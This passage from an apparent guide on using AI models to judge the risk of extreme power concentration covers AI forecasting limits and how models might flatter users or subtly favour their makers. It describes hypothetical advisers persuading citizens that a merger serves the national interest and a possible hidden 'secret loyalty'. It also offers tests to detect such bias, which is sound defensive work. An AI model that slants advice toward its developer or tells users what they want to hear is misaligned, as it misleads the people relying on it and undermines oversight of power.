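Other research looks at AI in the role of devil's advocate. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior group member felt less isolated when an AI also disagreed with the majority, but participants described its effect on decisions as subtle. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (2026) notes that people in this role struggle to argue for things they don't believe, and that constantly opposing others strains relationships; a model can keep objecting without that strain.

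An AI model asked to critique a scenario is still an assigned critic, so a team that uses one to find weak points before a meeting should also invite someone who actually disagrees with the scenario.

### Forecasting

AI systems now compete with professional forecasters on questions that resolve within months, but success on such questions is weak evidence that they can judge scenarios for 2045. A forecaster can often use recent news and a record of similar cases to answer a question about the next three months, and developers can correct a system's mistakes after each contest. None of this is available for extreme power concentration. It is also hard to test a model on old long-range questions, because the model's training data probably contains the answers.

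Even the outcome in 2045 will be weak evidence about who judged well. If extreme concentration hasn't happened, the doubter will have given that result a 93% probability and the worried reader 50%, a ratio of less than 2 to 1 in the doubter's favour. That is only one comparison, whereas a forecasting contest provides many in one season.

AI forecasters are more useful for questions that lead up to the indicators, such as whether any developer's lead will exceed six months by next summer.

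### A product judging its maker

Analysts who use Claude or ChatGPT for this assessment are asking a model how dangerous its own developer's power is. The matrix has a column on who controls Anthropic and another on the outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI. 80,000 Hours worries that AI advisers may subtly favour the companies that built them, either because the company trained them to or because nobody considered that their training might have that effect. In the Apex story, citizens ask their AI advisers about the merger, and the advisers persuasively argue that it serves the national interest.

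80,000 Hours suggests that AI models might be biased in favour of their makers, but gives no measurements. Research on models' tendency to agree with users makes an accidental bias easier to believe, because Batista and Griffiths attribute that tendency partly to training on people's ratings of answers. But a model that flatters its user doesn't necessarily favour its maker. It is also unclear how such a bias would affect the model's answers. A company might train its model to play down the risk, or to criticise the company so as to look fair. It might also profit from answers that exaggerate how powerful AI will become.

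An assessor can test for such a bias by swapping the company names. They could describe the founders' voting control and ask the model how strongly that control favours extreme concentration, first naming Anthropic and then a rival. They should repeat this several times because answers vary. A consistent gap would be a reason to distrust the model on that column. Finding no gap would be weaker evidence, since the model might recognise the real company from the details, and a simple test might miss a well-made secret loyalty.

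### Safeguards and their limits

- Use models from rival developers. If only one of them plays down a risk that involves its own maker, the comparison may reveal it. But the developers share some interests, such as avoiding strict regulation, and their models may share training data and so make the same mistakes. Suppose three models each get a fifth of yes-or-no questions wrong. If their errors are independent, all three will be wrong together less than 1% of the time. If the same false source misleads all of them on a tenth of the questions, it will happen at least 10% of the time.

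- Swap the sides in the prompt. Suppose a model puts the evidence on AI research at 3 to 1 for extreme concentration when the prompt sounds worried, and at 2 to 1 against it when the prompt sounds doubtful. The two answers average out at about 1.2 to 1 (the square root of 3 × ½), but the sixfold gap between them is a warning not to rely on either. Swapping does nothing about a bias that is the same in both versions, such as one in favour of the developer.

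- Hide the user's opinion. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*, found that a stated opinion biases the model's answer however the user phrases it. But a model may be able to guess the opinion from the choice of documents or from earlier conversations. Chen and colleagues also found that a bare "Are you sure?" can suppress a correct first answer, so a user who keeps pressing only when they dislike the reply will still steer the model.

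- Have people fill in the matrix first. They should list their hypotheses and enter their own figures before seeing the model's, and record the reason for every later change. This keeps the model from setting the starting point, and lets a reviewer see how far it moved them. People can resist a bad answer to some extent. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), they moved towards a model's answer less often when it was wrong, though some of the questions had answers they already knew or could work out. The limit is that people who have committed themselves on paper may accept only the suggestions that support what they wrote, which is the habit the matrix was supposed to correct.
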